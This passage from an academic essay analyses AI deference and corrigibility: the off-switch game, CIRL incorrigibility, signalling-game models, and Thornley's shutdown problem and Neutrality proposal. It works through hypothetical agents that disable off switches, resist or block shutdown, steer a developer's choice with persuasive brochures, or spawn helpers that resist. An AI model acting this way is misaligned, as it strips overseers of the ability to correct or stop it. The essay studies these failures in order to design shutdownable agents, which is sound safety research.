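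Incomparability is even harder to distinguish from noise. In one version of Gerasimou's more recent model, a person behaves as if she looked over the menu twice and chose an option only if it came first both times. On each look, an option's chance of coming first is its share of the menu's total value. Adding a third option to two of equal value raises her deferral rate from 50 to about 67 per cent if the third has the same value, but lowers it to 34 per cent if the third has eight times the value. The model can therefore explain why a longer menu sometimes makes people defer more and sometimes less. Gerasimou also finds that models in this family often fit survey data on film choices better than models in which not choosing has a fixed value.

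Every option in this model has a definite value, so the person has a complete ranking but is unsure of it. Yet if one of two equal options improves by 10 per cent, she still defers 49.9 per cent of the time. An observer applying the small-improvement test would mistake her for someone who finds the options incomparable.

### Paying for flexibility and for a coin toss

Many people value keeping their options open. Dean and McNeill (2014), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, asked people to choose between menus of contracts for a task that required real effort, and 48 per cent strictly preferred flexibility. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that people's attitudes to having a choice vary with their preferences over the options.

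Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offered 357 people a $5 coffee voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let a website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose at once or a week later, when they would know more about the website. When waiting was free, 22 per cent waited. When waiting reduced the voucher by $1, 14 per cent waited, a difference that is not statistically significant. When choosing at once cost $1 instead, 61 per cent waited.

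Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than committing themselves in advance. However, the last group earned an extra dollar by waiting, so its choices are weak evidence of how much people value flexibility. The first group's choices are better evidence, and 78 per cent of that group turned down free information, perhaps because returning a week later was a nuisance. In any case, waiting brought information, so the experiment tests flexibility and does not show whether anyone found the vouchers incomparable.

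Other experiments let people leave the choice to chance. In Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), subjects faced a series of choices between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds on the same two prizes, and could let a random device choose for them. About half used the device more than once, which Cettolin and Riedl say models with complete preferences cannot explain. In a follow-up that Costa-Gomes and colleagues describe, half of these repeat users were never willing to pay a small amount for the device, and about a third always were.

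Cettolin and Riedl think the people who used the device but would not pay for it had incomplete preferences, and those who paid had a taste for randomising. Danan and Ziegelmeyer, by contrast, treated paying to postpone as the sign of incompleteness. Cettolin and Riedl's reading fits the theory better. An agent that cannot rank two options may let a coin decide, but its preferences give it no reason to pay for the coin. They also give it no reason to pay to postpone when there is nothing to learn, so people who do that must have some further motive, such as a dislike of deciding.

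In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) work out which choices broad classes of complete preferences allow. Any other choice reveals that the person cannot rank the options. They find that when people's choices violate expected-utility theory, more flexible models with complete preferences often cannot explain them either. They attribute deliberate randomising to indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences, so asking for a coin toss does not by itself show that a person cannot rank the options.

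### Models of indecision fitted to moral choices

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of young dependents. In a pilot with 15 questions, 60 people had to pick a patient, while another 62 could also choose to flip a coin.

When people had to choose, 83 per cent of their answers favoured the more popular patient in each pair. When they could flip a coin instead, they did so in 30 per cent of cases, and 89 per cent of their other answers favoured the more popular patient. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient lowers that share to 77 per cent. Neither figure matches the 83 per cent from forced choices, so one cannot work out what people would choose if they had to by ignoring their indecision or splitting it evenly.

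McElfresh and colleagues then fitted several models to the answers of 106 people who had each considered 40 pairs and flipped a coin at least once. This table shows how many people's answers each model predicted best.

| Model of when a person flips a coin | People it predicted best |
|---|---|
| A neural network with no stated reason | 30 |
| The patients are about equally deserving | 29 |
| Both patients are very deserving | 22 |
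| One patient is far more deserving | 11 |
| Neither patient is deserving enough | 8 |
| Standard choice model | 5 |
| At random | 1 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature by some margin | 0 |

The model in the last row is the closest to the unanimity test, and it was not the best model for any participant. This counts against assuming that people who decline to choose are applying that test to the features they are shown. They may still find the options incomparable, since they may weigh considerations other than the three features. When two patients differed only in that one had three drinks a week and the other four, the unanimity test would have favoured the lighter drinker. People who had to choose overwhelmingly favoured that patient too, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that people may use a coin because it seems fair, or to avoid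 responsibility for a difficult decision.

### What follows for an AI agent and its developer

The experiments show that some people will pay to put off a choice and that forcing them to choose can make their answers less consistent. They do not show that a machine with incomplete preferences would defer. People find some decisions tiring or unpleasant, but an assistant with the same gaps in its preferences might not have that reason to avoid choosing. The deferred decisions in these experiments also went back to the same person or to a random device. None tested whether people would leave a choice to someone else with her own view of it, as a developer wants the assistant to do.

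The results apply more directly to the developer. If both standards are right, she may find the clinic and the school as hard to compare as the assistant does, and put off the decision too. A second delay would take another half point off each score for handing over, lowering it from (5.5, 5.5) to (5, 5), which is no better than returning the grant. If she has to answer at once, her choice may be close to arbitrary, like the forced comparisons that worry Benavoli and colleagues.

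## Game models in which an AI hands the choice to a human

AI safety researchers have built game models in which an AI can leave a choice to a human who has her own view of it. In the best-known model, the AI has complete preferences and defers because it is uncertain what the human wants. Later models allow the human to judge the options by several standards and be unable to rank them.

### The off-switch game

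*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a game between a robot and a human who can switch it off. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can do nothing, which amounts to switching itself off. Or it can defer, telling the human what it would like to do and waiting for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximise the human's utility, but only she knows how much utility the action would give her. Doing nothing gives her zero utility.

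Neth recounts an example by Stuart Russell, who helped to design the game. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she refuses and gets zero. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

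The general result follows in the same way. Let G be the probability that the action is good for the human times its average benefit when it is good. Let L be the probability that it is bad times its average harm when it is bad. In the hotel case, G is 18 and L is 0.4 × 20 = 8. Acting is worth G − L. Deferring is worth G, because the human stops the action whenever it is bad. Deferring therefore beats acting by L and beats doing nothing by G, so its advantage over the better of the two is

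Δ = min(G, L).

The robot's gain from deferring to a rational human is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to Good's theorem on free information, since the robot learns from the human's decision whether the action is worth taking. The comparison holds only because her decision depends on the action's value. If the robot were switched off at random, the value of deferring would be an average of the values of acting and doing nothing, so it could not exceed both.

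The theorem assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and that the human knows her own utility and acts on it. It also assumes that asking her does not itself reduce utility and that she is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

In the grant example, this case arises when the standards are rival hypotheses and the developer knows which is right. The assistant can fund the clinic, return the grant for a score of 5, or propose the clinic and let the developer decide. If the two standards are equally likely to be right, funding the clinic has an expected score of 6. Proposing it has an expected score of 7.5, because the developer approves it for a score of 10 if the health standard is right and otherwise returns the grant for a score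 of 5. The assistant therefore defers, even though it can rank all three options.

### Humans who make mistakes

If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it gains nothing by letting the human decide, and it loses something if she might decide wrongly. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

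For a robot that is uncertain, they assume that its beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The advantage of deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C),

where π(U) is the probability that she allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is more uncertain and when her decisions respond more strongly to what the action is worth. It has less reason when it expects a large benefit or harm and she often overrules it.

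Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow for any beliefs and any pattern of errors. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e whether the action is good or bad, their approach makes deferring worth G(1 − e) − Le. The robot then does best to defer only if e is at most

min(G, L) / (G + L).

In the hotel case this limit is 8/26, or about 31 per cent. When the assistant proposes the clinic at even odds, the limit is 37.5 per cent.

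A designer could raise the limit by increasing the robot's uncertainty, but this can also make the robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that received a noisy reading of a customer's preferences. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the reading justified. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

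### Neth's objections

Neth argues that real AI agents may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. An agent that does not maximise expected utility, or that doubts its own updating, may refuse free information, and it would then have no reason to ask what the human wants.

Even an agent that values learning may not defer, because people's answers can mislead it. Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. Suppose Rob is now more confident about the hotel and thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking if e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is such a case in which Rob is confident enough to book without asking.

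Here deferring to Alice is worth less than learning from her answer. At an error rate of 2 per cent, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7. Asking and then doing whatever seems best is worth 40, the same as not asking, because Rob would book the hotel even if Alice seemed to refuse. Rob stops deferring at exactly the error rate at which it would start to ignore a refusal. An agent that satisfies Good's assumptions always has reason to listen to Alice, but this doesn't give her control over it.

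Neth accepts that Rob is right not to ask if Alice's answers are unreliable, the hotel is very probably a good choice, and Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the game was supposed to make AI agents safe without requiring designers to specify human preferences correctly. If answers can mislead, whether an agent defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which may be just as hard to specify. The stakes may also be higher than in booking a hotel. Neth considers an AI whose plan to stop climate change would turn the sky permanently orange, and which carries out the plan without asking because it is confident in it.

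Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how much damage a wrong specification could do. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) An AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that a sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at 54. An AI with this error takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, even if she orders it to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, an average loss of 2.5, which is more than she can hope to gain in the rest. Hard-wiring the AI to obey the shutdown order lets her average 0.9, but only if the AI cannot avoid the situation where she can give it.

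### When each side knows only part of the facts

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI can run some code to delete files. Only the human knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the AI knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

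| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff is 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes does better by not asking, even though it and the human want the same thing and the human makes no mistakes.

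Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the AI has observed nothing relevant that the human doesn't already know, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. If neither condition holds, giving her more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, letting her see the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the best average payoff from 1 to 4/3. To achieve the higher payoff, the AI must ask her about only one kind of code, whereas it asked about both when she saw only the first digit.

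### A robot that learns from stated preferences

In the off-switch game, the robot starts with some beliefs about the human. Benavoli and colleagues model where these beliefs come from. They use a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message and another player acts on it. The human's private information is her utility function, and her message is a list of choices she has made between pairs of options. The robot uses the list to estimate her utility function with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that produces a probability distribution over possible functions. It then implements a new option x, keeps the status quo o, or defers to her.

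The human perceives each option's utility with random noise, so she is more likely to choose wrongly when the options are close in utility. Benavoli and colleagues find this more realistic than the model of Wängberg and colleagues, in which a human who errs acts as if to minimise her own utility. Their Proposition 1 distinguishes four cases.

| Does the human err? | Is the robot certain of her utility? | Deferring |
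|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | As good as the best alternative |
| Yes | Yes | Never optimal |
| No | No | Always optimal |
| Yes | No | Optimal if its expected utility is at least that of acting and of keeping the status quo |

As in the off-switch game, deferring to a human who never errs always yields the better option. If the human can err, a robot that is certain which option is better can avoid her mistakes by choosing for itself.

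Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should not build robots that estimate human preferences with a single best guess. In 1,000 simulated games, each with a message of 30 noisy preferences, such a robot never deferred. Robots that used any of three approximations to the full probability distribution sometimes did. If asking carries any penalty, a robot that is certain never defers, even to a human who never errs. Rob, who is uncertain, would still ask in the first hotel case if the penalty were below 8.

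Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who declines to choose between options whose utilities differ by less than some threshold. She has a single utility function, so a large enough improvement to either option would lead her to choose it. In this version, deferring is dominated if the robot is certain of her utility and the options are too close for her to tell apart. This result depends on the model's assumption that she incurs a penalty for failing to choose.

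### How forced comparisons look to the robot

Two options conflict when each is better by one of the human's utilities. With utilities ν₁ and ν₂, this happens if, for example,

ν₁(x) − ν₁(y) > 0 and ν₂(x) − ν₂(y) < 0.

(Benavoli and colleagues print the second difference with x and y reversed, which would make x better by both measures.) The clinic and the school conflict because the clinic is 8 points better for health and 8 points worse for education.

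Benavoli and colleagues ask what happens if someone forces a human to choose between such options. They suppose that she puts a weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second, but that the weight varies from one occasion to the next around an average of t. Their Lemma 4 shows that she then prefers x to y with a probability of approximately

Φ( [tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂] / [τ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|] ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two differences above, τ is the standard deviation of her weight, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as the choices of someone with a single utility function who makes random errors. The difference is that the errors are larger when the utilities conflict more.

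Suppose the developer's weight on health averages 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.05. She chooses the clinic over the school whenever this weight is above 0.5, which is about 84 per cent of the time. She always chooses the improved clinic over the original, because no weight favours the original. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will conclude that she values the clinic at 6.4 and the school at 5.6, and that she gets the comparison wrong 16 per cent of the time. If it is certain of this, it expects a value of 6.4 from funding the clinic without asking her and about 6.27 from letting her choose, so it funds the clinic.

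But the developer did not make a mistake by choosing the school over the clinic, because there is no correct value for the weight she puts on health. Developers who train AI systems on forced comparisons may therefore teach them to distrust people who merely find some choices hard to settle.

The lemma shows that the human appears to err, but Proposition 1 rules out deferring to such a human only if the robot is certain of her utility. A robot that is uncertain of it may still defer. In the first hotel case, Rob would ask Alice even if 30 per cent of her answers seemed to be mistakes. The lemma therefore does not quite establish Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that we must abandon completeness to restore the robot's reason to defer.

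### Allowing the human to have several utilities

Benavoli and colleagues then give the human several utilities and let her report that neither of two options is better. Each of the robot's moves now has a list of expected scores, and the robot compares moves by unanimity or by a form of E-admissibility. If the robot defers, she allows x only if it beats the status quo, and otherwise keeps the status quo. Their Proposition 5 covers the same four cases as before:

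- If the human never errs, deferring is never dominated, whether or not the robot is certain of her utilities.
- If she errs and the robot is certain, deferring is always dominated.
- If she errs and the robot is uncertain, the answer depends on the case.

They describe this as essentially equivalent to Proposition 1, but it gives the robot less reason to defer. Suppose the grant has gone to the school, and the assistant, which knows all the scores, could move it to the clinic. If the assistant defers, the developer keeps the grant at the school, which scores (2, 10), because the clinic does not beat it. If the assistant moves the grant itself, the grant goes to the clinic, which scores (10, 2). Neither choice beats the other, so maximality permits the assistant either to ask her or to move the grant without asking. In Proposition 1, by contrast, deferring to a human who never errs is at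 least as good as any other action.

According to Benavoli and colleagues, a robot that cannot rank its options remains undecided and takes no action. But keeping the status quo is one of its three moves, and its preferences don't favor that move over the others. A designer who wants the robot to defer would have to add a rule, such as "defer whenever deferring is permissible". Carey discusses a similar rule for an AI that is indifferent to being shut down, and objects that the AI would then defer whenever it could be shut down, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

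The claim about an uncertain robot is also false in general. Suppose the status quo is to return the grant, which the developer scores at (5, 5) on her two standards, and a charity has applied for the money. She would score its project at either (10, 2) or (2, 10), and the assistant thinks these equally likely. Neither score beats (5, 5) on both standards, so she returns the grant if the assistant defers to her. If the assistant funds the charity without asking, the expected score is (6, 6), which is higher on both standards. Deferring is therefore dominated, even though the developer never errs.

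The proof fails because it applies the argument for a single utility to each standard separately. That would work if the developer could take the better health score from one option and the better education score from the other, but she must accept or reject the project as a whole. The problem also arises when the conflict is less extreme. If the project's two scores are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, deferring yields about 5.91 on each standard and acting yields 6.

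So a human who keeps the status quo whenever her standards conflict can give the robot a reason to bypass her. In the charity case, she could not complain that the outcome was worse than the one she would have chosen, since the two are incomparable. She could still object that the decision was hers to make, but the model assigns value only to outcomes, not to who decides.

Deferring is not always dominated when the human errs and the robot is certain. Suppose the grant is with the school and the developer would mistakenly approve a move to the clinic one time in ten. Deferring then scores 2.8 for health and 9.2 for education. That is better than the school for health and better than the clinic for education, so neither option beats deferring on both. Deferring is ruled out in such cases under the form of E-admissibility that Benavoli and colleagues use, because that rule permits only moves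 that are best on at least one of the listed utilities, and deferring is best on neither.

Much therefore depends on the assumption that the human keeps the status quo when neither option wins. An earlier version of the work, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), does not make this assumption. It defines the payoff for deferring only when one option beats the other, so the payoff is undefined when the human cannot rank them.

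### Precise learning and imprecise beliefs

Neth suggests that AI agents may need sets of probabilities because they will often lack the information to settle on precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that this confuses how a machine learns with what it learns. A machine can use ordinary, precise probabilities to learn that a person has incomplete preferences. They demonstrate this with a simulated human who has two utility functions. She makes 100 choices among 60 options and may select more than one option when none of those selected is better than the others. The machine recovers both functions from these choices, except for differences that would not affect what she chooses.

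This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a machine with precise beliefs must treat people's preferences as complete, but it does not answer Neth's concern that designers may have no grounds for choosing one set of initial beliefs over another. The demonstration gives that concern some support. Her choices reveal the order in which each utility function ranks the options, but not how far apart they are. The robot's estimates of the gains and losses therefore depend partly on its initial beliefs, and its decision to defer depends on those estimates. In the signalling game, both players know the initial distribution from which her utilities come, but the earlier version of the work concedes that this is unlikely in real applications.

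Their replies to Neth's other points are mixed. Exact updating is intractable, but their simulations suggest that approximate updating is much better than ignoring uncertainty. They prove that the human has no reason to send dishonest messages to a robot that is trying to satisfy her preferences, but they expect deception once there are several people or several AI systems. They accept that an AI that fails to update on what people tell it remains an open problem.

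### If the developer cannot rank the options either

In the original game, if the human switches the robot off, it can infer that the action was bad for her. This no longer follows if she has several standards. A developer who turns down the clinic and returns the grant has shown only that the clinic, at (10, 2), does not beat (5, 5) on both standards. If the assistant takes her refusal to mean that the clinic is worse, it will learn a preference she does not have, just as it might from a forced comparison. In Benavoli and colleagues' game, the human can report in her message that she finds two options incomparable, but once the robot defers to her, she can only let it go ahead or switch it off.

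Something other than her preferences must then determine her choice. In Lemma 4 it is a weight that varies between occasions, and in Proposition 5 it is the status quo. Benavoli and colleagues also cite research in which people first discard every option that another beats, then choose among the rest by a secondary criterion, often partly at random. If both standards are right, the expected scores for handing over the grant depend on which procedure the developer uses.

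| How the developer settles the choice | Scores for handing over |
|---|---|
| Keeps the status quo, which is to return the grant | (5, 5) |
| Keeps the status quo, which is to fund the clinic | (10, 2) |
| Uses a varying weight that favours each project half the time | (6, 6) |
| Uses a varying weight that favours the clinic 84 per cent of the time | (8.7, 3.3) |

The two standards are the same in every row. To predict what will happen if it defers, the assistant needs to know which procedure the developer follows and, if she keeps the status quo, which option that is. If she could answer "I cannot rank these", the assistant would know her preferences more accurately, but she would still need a rule for what happens to the grant.

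## Whether incomplete preferences stop an agent from steering the developer's decision

After handing over the choice, the assistant may still be able to influence the developer's decision about the grant. Suppose that both standards are right and that she is as likely to pick the clinic as the school, so handing over the choice has expected scores of (6, 6). The assistant could spend part of the grant on a brochure that praises the clinic. This would lower both scores by k points but raise the chance that she picks the clinic to 90 per cent, for expected scores of (9.2 − k, 2.8 − k). If k is below 3.2, this is better than (6, 6) for health and worse for education. The assistant then cannot rank steering her against leaving her alone, so maximality permits it to steer her.

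An assistant with incomplete preferences may even give up more points for the brochure than one with complete preferences would. An assistant that put a fixed weight of 0.55 on health, for example, would value the clinic at 6.4 and the school at 5.6, so it would give up at most 0.32 points for the brochure. By themselves, incomplete preferences give the assistant no reason either to steer the developer's decision or to refrain from steering it.

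The assistant could instead compare its options separately for each choice the developer might make. If she picks the clinic, the scores are (10, 2) without the brochure and (10 − k, 2 − k) with it. If she picks the school, they are (2, 10) without it and (2 − k, 10 − k) with it. The brochure wastes money in both cases, so an assistant that reasons this way will not buy it at any price. If the brochure is free, the options are equal in both cases, and the comparison gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Thornley's proposal for AI agents that do not resist shutdown depends on this way of comparing options.

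### The shutdown problem

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues described the challenge of building agents that let their programmers correct them or turn them off. Thornley's narrower version, the shutdown problem, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* sets out a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024 about an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make a press more likely. The theorem shows that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed.

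The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. It prefers higher chances of better lotteries, and it is indifferent to shifts of probability between lotteries between which it is indifferent. It plans by working backwards from its predicted later choices. It is also indifferent between courses of events that differ only in whether it tampered with the button.

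Completeness is not among the six, so the theorem may not cover an agent with no preference about the button. *The Shutdown Problem* gives a simple version of a further argument that does assume completeness. To be useful, a money-making agent must prefer a long run in which it earns $2 to an equally long run in which it earns $1. A short run ends early because someone presses the button. If the agent is indifferent between the short run and the $1 run, it must prefer the $2 run to the short run. If it is indifferent between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. Adding long runs that earn $3, $4 and so on doesn't change this, because an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between the short run and at most one of them. It must have a preference between the short run and each of the others, so it often has a reason to interfere with the button.

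In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent with a settled goal has reason to make human override less likely, but exempts agents with incomplete preferences like those Thornley proposes.

### Why the agent should compare case by case

Thornley proposes giving agents gaps in their preferences through a condition called POST. Under POST, an agent has preferences between many courses of events in which it is shut down at the same time, but none between courses in which it is shut down at different times. In one example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. It would have to give up one paperclip to resist, but resisting would make a late shutdown much more likely.

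| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90 per cent likely) | 3 paperclips (10 per cent likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10 per cent likely) | 2 paperclips (90 per cent likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. But allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that compares its options separately for each shutdown time allows it. Thornley calls this way of choosing Neutrality. A neutral agent chooses X over Y if both could lead to exactly the same shutdown times, X is at least as good as Y for each of those times, and X is better for at least one.

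Such reasoning can go badly wrong. Thornley discusses an example from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you return to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, you will wish you had kept the money. You should still pay, because paying makes a smashed windscreen much less likely, and you would rather lose $10 than a windscreen. An agent that satisfies POST has no such preference between a long run and a short one, so it has nothing to gain by changing the odds. Its incomplete preferences make it reasonable to follow a principle that stops it from steering, though they do not stop it by themselves.

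### The conditions behind Neutrality

POST concerns courses of events, but a real agent chooses between lotteries. Thornley therefore derives Neutrality in steps, each of which needs further conditions.

| Starting point | Added conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| POST | Negative Dominance, Acyclicity and Non-Arbitrariness | The agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some chance to exactly the same lengths |
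| That result | The agent does not pay to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between | Neutrality |
| Neutrality | Maximality, and resisting shutdown is costly | The agent never resists shutdown |

Negative Dominance allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Under POST, this rules out preferences between lotteries whose possible results have no lengths in common.

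The argument is longer for lotteries that share only some lengths. Non-Arbitrariness holds that if the agent has any preferences between such lotteries, it must prefer one option to another whenever the first is very likely to turn out better and cannot turn out worse. Thornley shows that this leads to a cycle of preferences. The simplest version has three equally likely states of the world, and turning out better in two of them is enough for the agent to prefer an option.

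| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3, short run | $3, short run | $3, short run |
| 2 | $2, short run | $2, short run | $5, long run |
| 3 | $1, short run | $4, long run | $4, long run |
| 4 | $3, long run | $3, long run | $3, long run |
| 5 | $5, short run | $2, long run | $2, long run |
| 6 | $4, short run | $4, short run | $1, long run |

Each option earns more than the next in two states. In the remaining state, the two runs differ in length, so the agent has no preference between them. Option 6 compares with option 1 in the same way, so if this were enough for the agent to prefer each option to the next, its preferences would form a cycle, which violates Acyclicity. The agent must therefore have no preferences between lotteries that share only some lengths.

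The second row of the derivation contains the condition that stops the agent from steering. Thornley illustrates it with an ice cream shop where spinning a wheel decides your flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours, you will not bribe the server to bias the wheel. Thornley expects training to instil this condition because it will discourage agents from wasting their users' money, for example by bribing a barista to hand over the right-hand cup of coffee instead of an identical left-hand one.

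The condition is plausible, but the assistant with two standards violates it, because maximality permits it to buy the brochure. Any agent with gaps in its preferences and a multi-utility representation also violates it, provided that costs can be arbitrarily small. Suppose that an agent cannot rank the clinic and the school, and that it prefers even odds of each to paying any price, however small, for a 90 per cent chance of the clinic. By continuity, it weakly prefers even odds even when the shift is free. By independence, we can remove what the two lotteries share, so the agent weakly prefers the school to the clinic. The same argument with a 90 per cent chance of the school shows that it weakly prefers the clinic to the school. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, which contradicts the assumption that it cannot rank them.

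A neutral agent must therefore violate independence as well as completeness. Thornley accepts this, and also accepts that money pumps aimed at neutral agents might give them a reason to change their own preferences. Thornley replies that changing them would be difficult and take resources, and that a neutral agent would do it in the way that used the fewest resources, which people would probably notice.

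The last row of the derivation assumes that resisting shutdown uses up time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. If so, for each way of resisting there is a way of allowing shutdown that is better given some length and no worse given any other. Maximality then rules out resisting.

An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown might choose between them at random, and so resist shutdown some of the time. Thornley answers that a competent agent never faces that choice in practice, because every action leaves some chance of shutdown at each possible time. If an agent gave one of those times zero probability and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could ever raise that probability.

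### How a neutral agent behaves

Neutrality alone does not tell an agent whether to invest. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. Earning now is better if shutdown comes early and investing is better if it comes late. Thornley therefore derives a stronger principle, Neutrality+, by assuming that the agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms among lotteries of any one length, that its preferences are transitive, and that they satisfy a weak form of independence. The developer also has to train the agent to compare gains across different lengths. It then chooses X over Y whenever

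Σ_l u_l(X_l) > Σ_l u_l(Y_l),

where X_l is what X yields given length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for that length. If a dollar counts the same at either length, earning now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. The formula leaves out the probability of each length. The agent therefore behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when shutdown comes, although it may know perfectly well that it can.

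Under Neutrality+, the agent also ranks every pair of lotteries that give some chance to the same finite set of lengths. If a competent agent faces only choices of this kind after training, its preferences among those options are complete. Thornley says that the incomplete preferences play a vital but indirect role, because developers instil them in training and they later lead the agent to ignore the odds of early shutdown. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) gives early evidence that training can have this effect. It found that training made agents significantly less likely to give something up to influence the time of shutdown in new settings.

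An agent that ignores the odds of being shut down can act recklessly. Thornley imagines an agent that can earn $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing makes early shutdown 99 per cent likely, and working makes it 1 per cent likely. A neutral agent steals, because it ends up a dollar richer than if it had worked, whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley's main reply is that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft, which they could not do if it resisted.

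### Free and accidental steering

If resisting shutdown takes no extra resources, Neutrality does not rule it out. Thornley gives the example of an agent that builds its paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of the shutdown button. The agent used no extra resources to block the button, so it would not save any by leaving the button clear. Thornley suggests installing several independent ways to shut the agent down, since it is unlikely to block them all by chance.

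An agent can often steer a person's decision without giving up anything it wants. When the assistant writes to the developer about the two projects, it has to mention one first, and the order may affect her choice. Picking the order at random may average out that effect. But the assistant could also choose the examples, the adjectives and the time of day, and most of the letters it could write might favour the clinic, so even a random choice among them could steer her. A developer could discourage obvious persuasion, for instance by training the assistant to dislike it. Thornley makes a similar suggestion for shutdown, and notes that even a weak and patchy aversion would discourage resistance in more situations.

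Sometimes an agent learns something from still being in operation. Suppose that resisting shutdown and surviving would show the paperclip agent that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips, instead of the 3 it expects if it allows shutdown and survives anyway. Allowing shutdown is then better if shutdown comes early, and resisting is better if shutdown comes late, so Neutrality does not settle the choice. Neutrality+ favours resisting, by 10 to 4, if paperclips count the same at either length. Thornley replies that surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore put very little effort into resisting, which in the example raises its chance of a late shutdown only from 10 to 10.01 per cent.

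An agent might also create other agents that resist on its behalf. Copies of a neutral agent will be neutral too, and Thornley argues that to get a different kind of helper, the agent would have to train one, which is hard to do and easy to notice. This argument is weaker if the agent can use an existing system that nobody has trained to be neutral.

### Arrangements made in advance

John Wentworth sees two difficulties in the shutdown problem. The behaviour we want from the agent implies that its preferences are incomplete, and agents with incomplete preferences tend to become trammelled. For instance, they may come to cause a press in some situations and prevent one in others. Trammelling can turn a lack of preference into a preference, but it cannot reverse a preference the agent already has, and a neutral agent prefers not to give anything up to shift the odds.

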